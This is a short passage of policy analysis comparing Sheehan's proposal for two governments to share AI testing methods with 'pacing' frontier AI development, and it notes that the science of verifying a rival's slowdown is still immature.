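Sheehan's proposal requires less of both governments than pacing does. A country loses little by sharing a testing method that the other side fails to use, but if it slows its frontier AI development, it needs to know whether its rival has slowed too. Leicht and Singer observe that the science of checking this is still young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Sheehan accepts that working in parallel may not be enough if the technology moves quickly, in which case both governments would have to attempt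 something harder.
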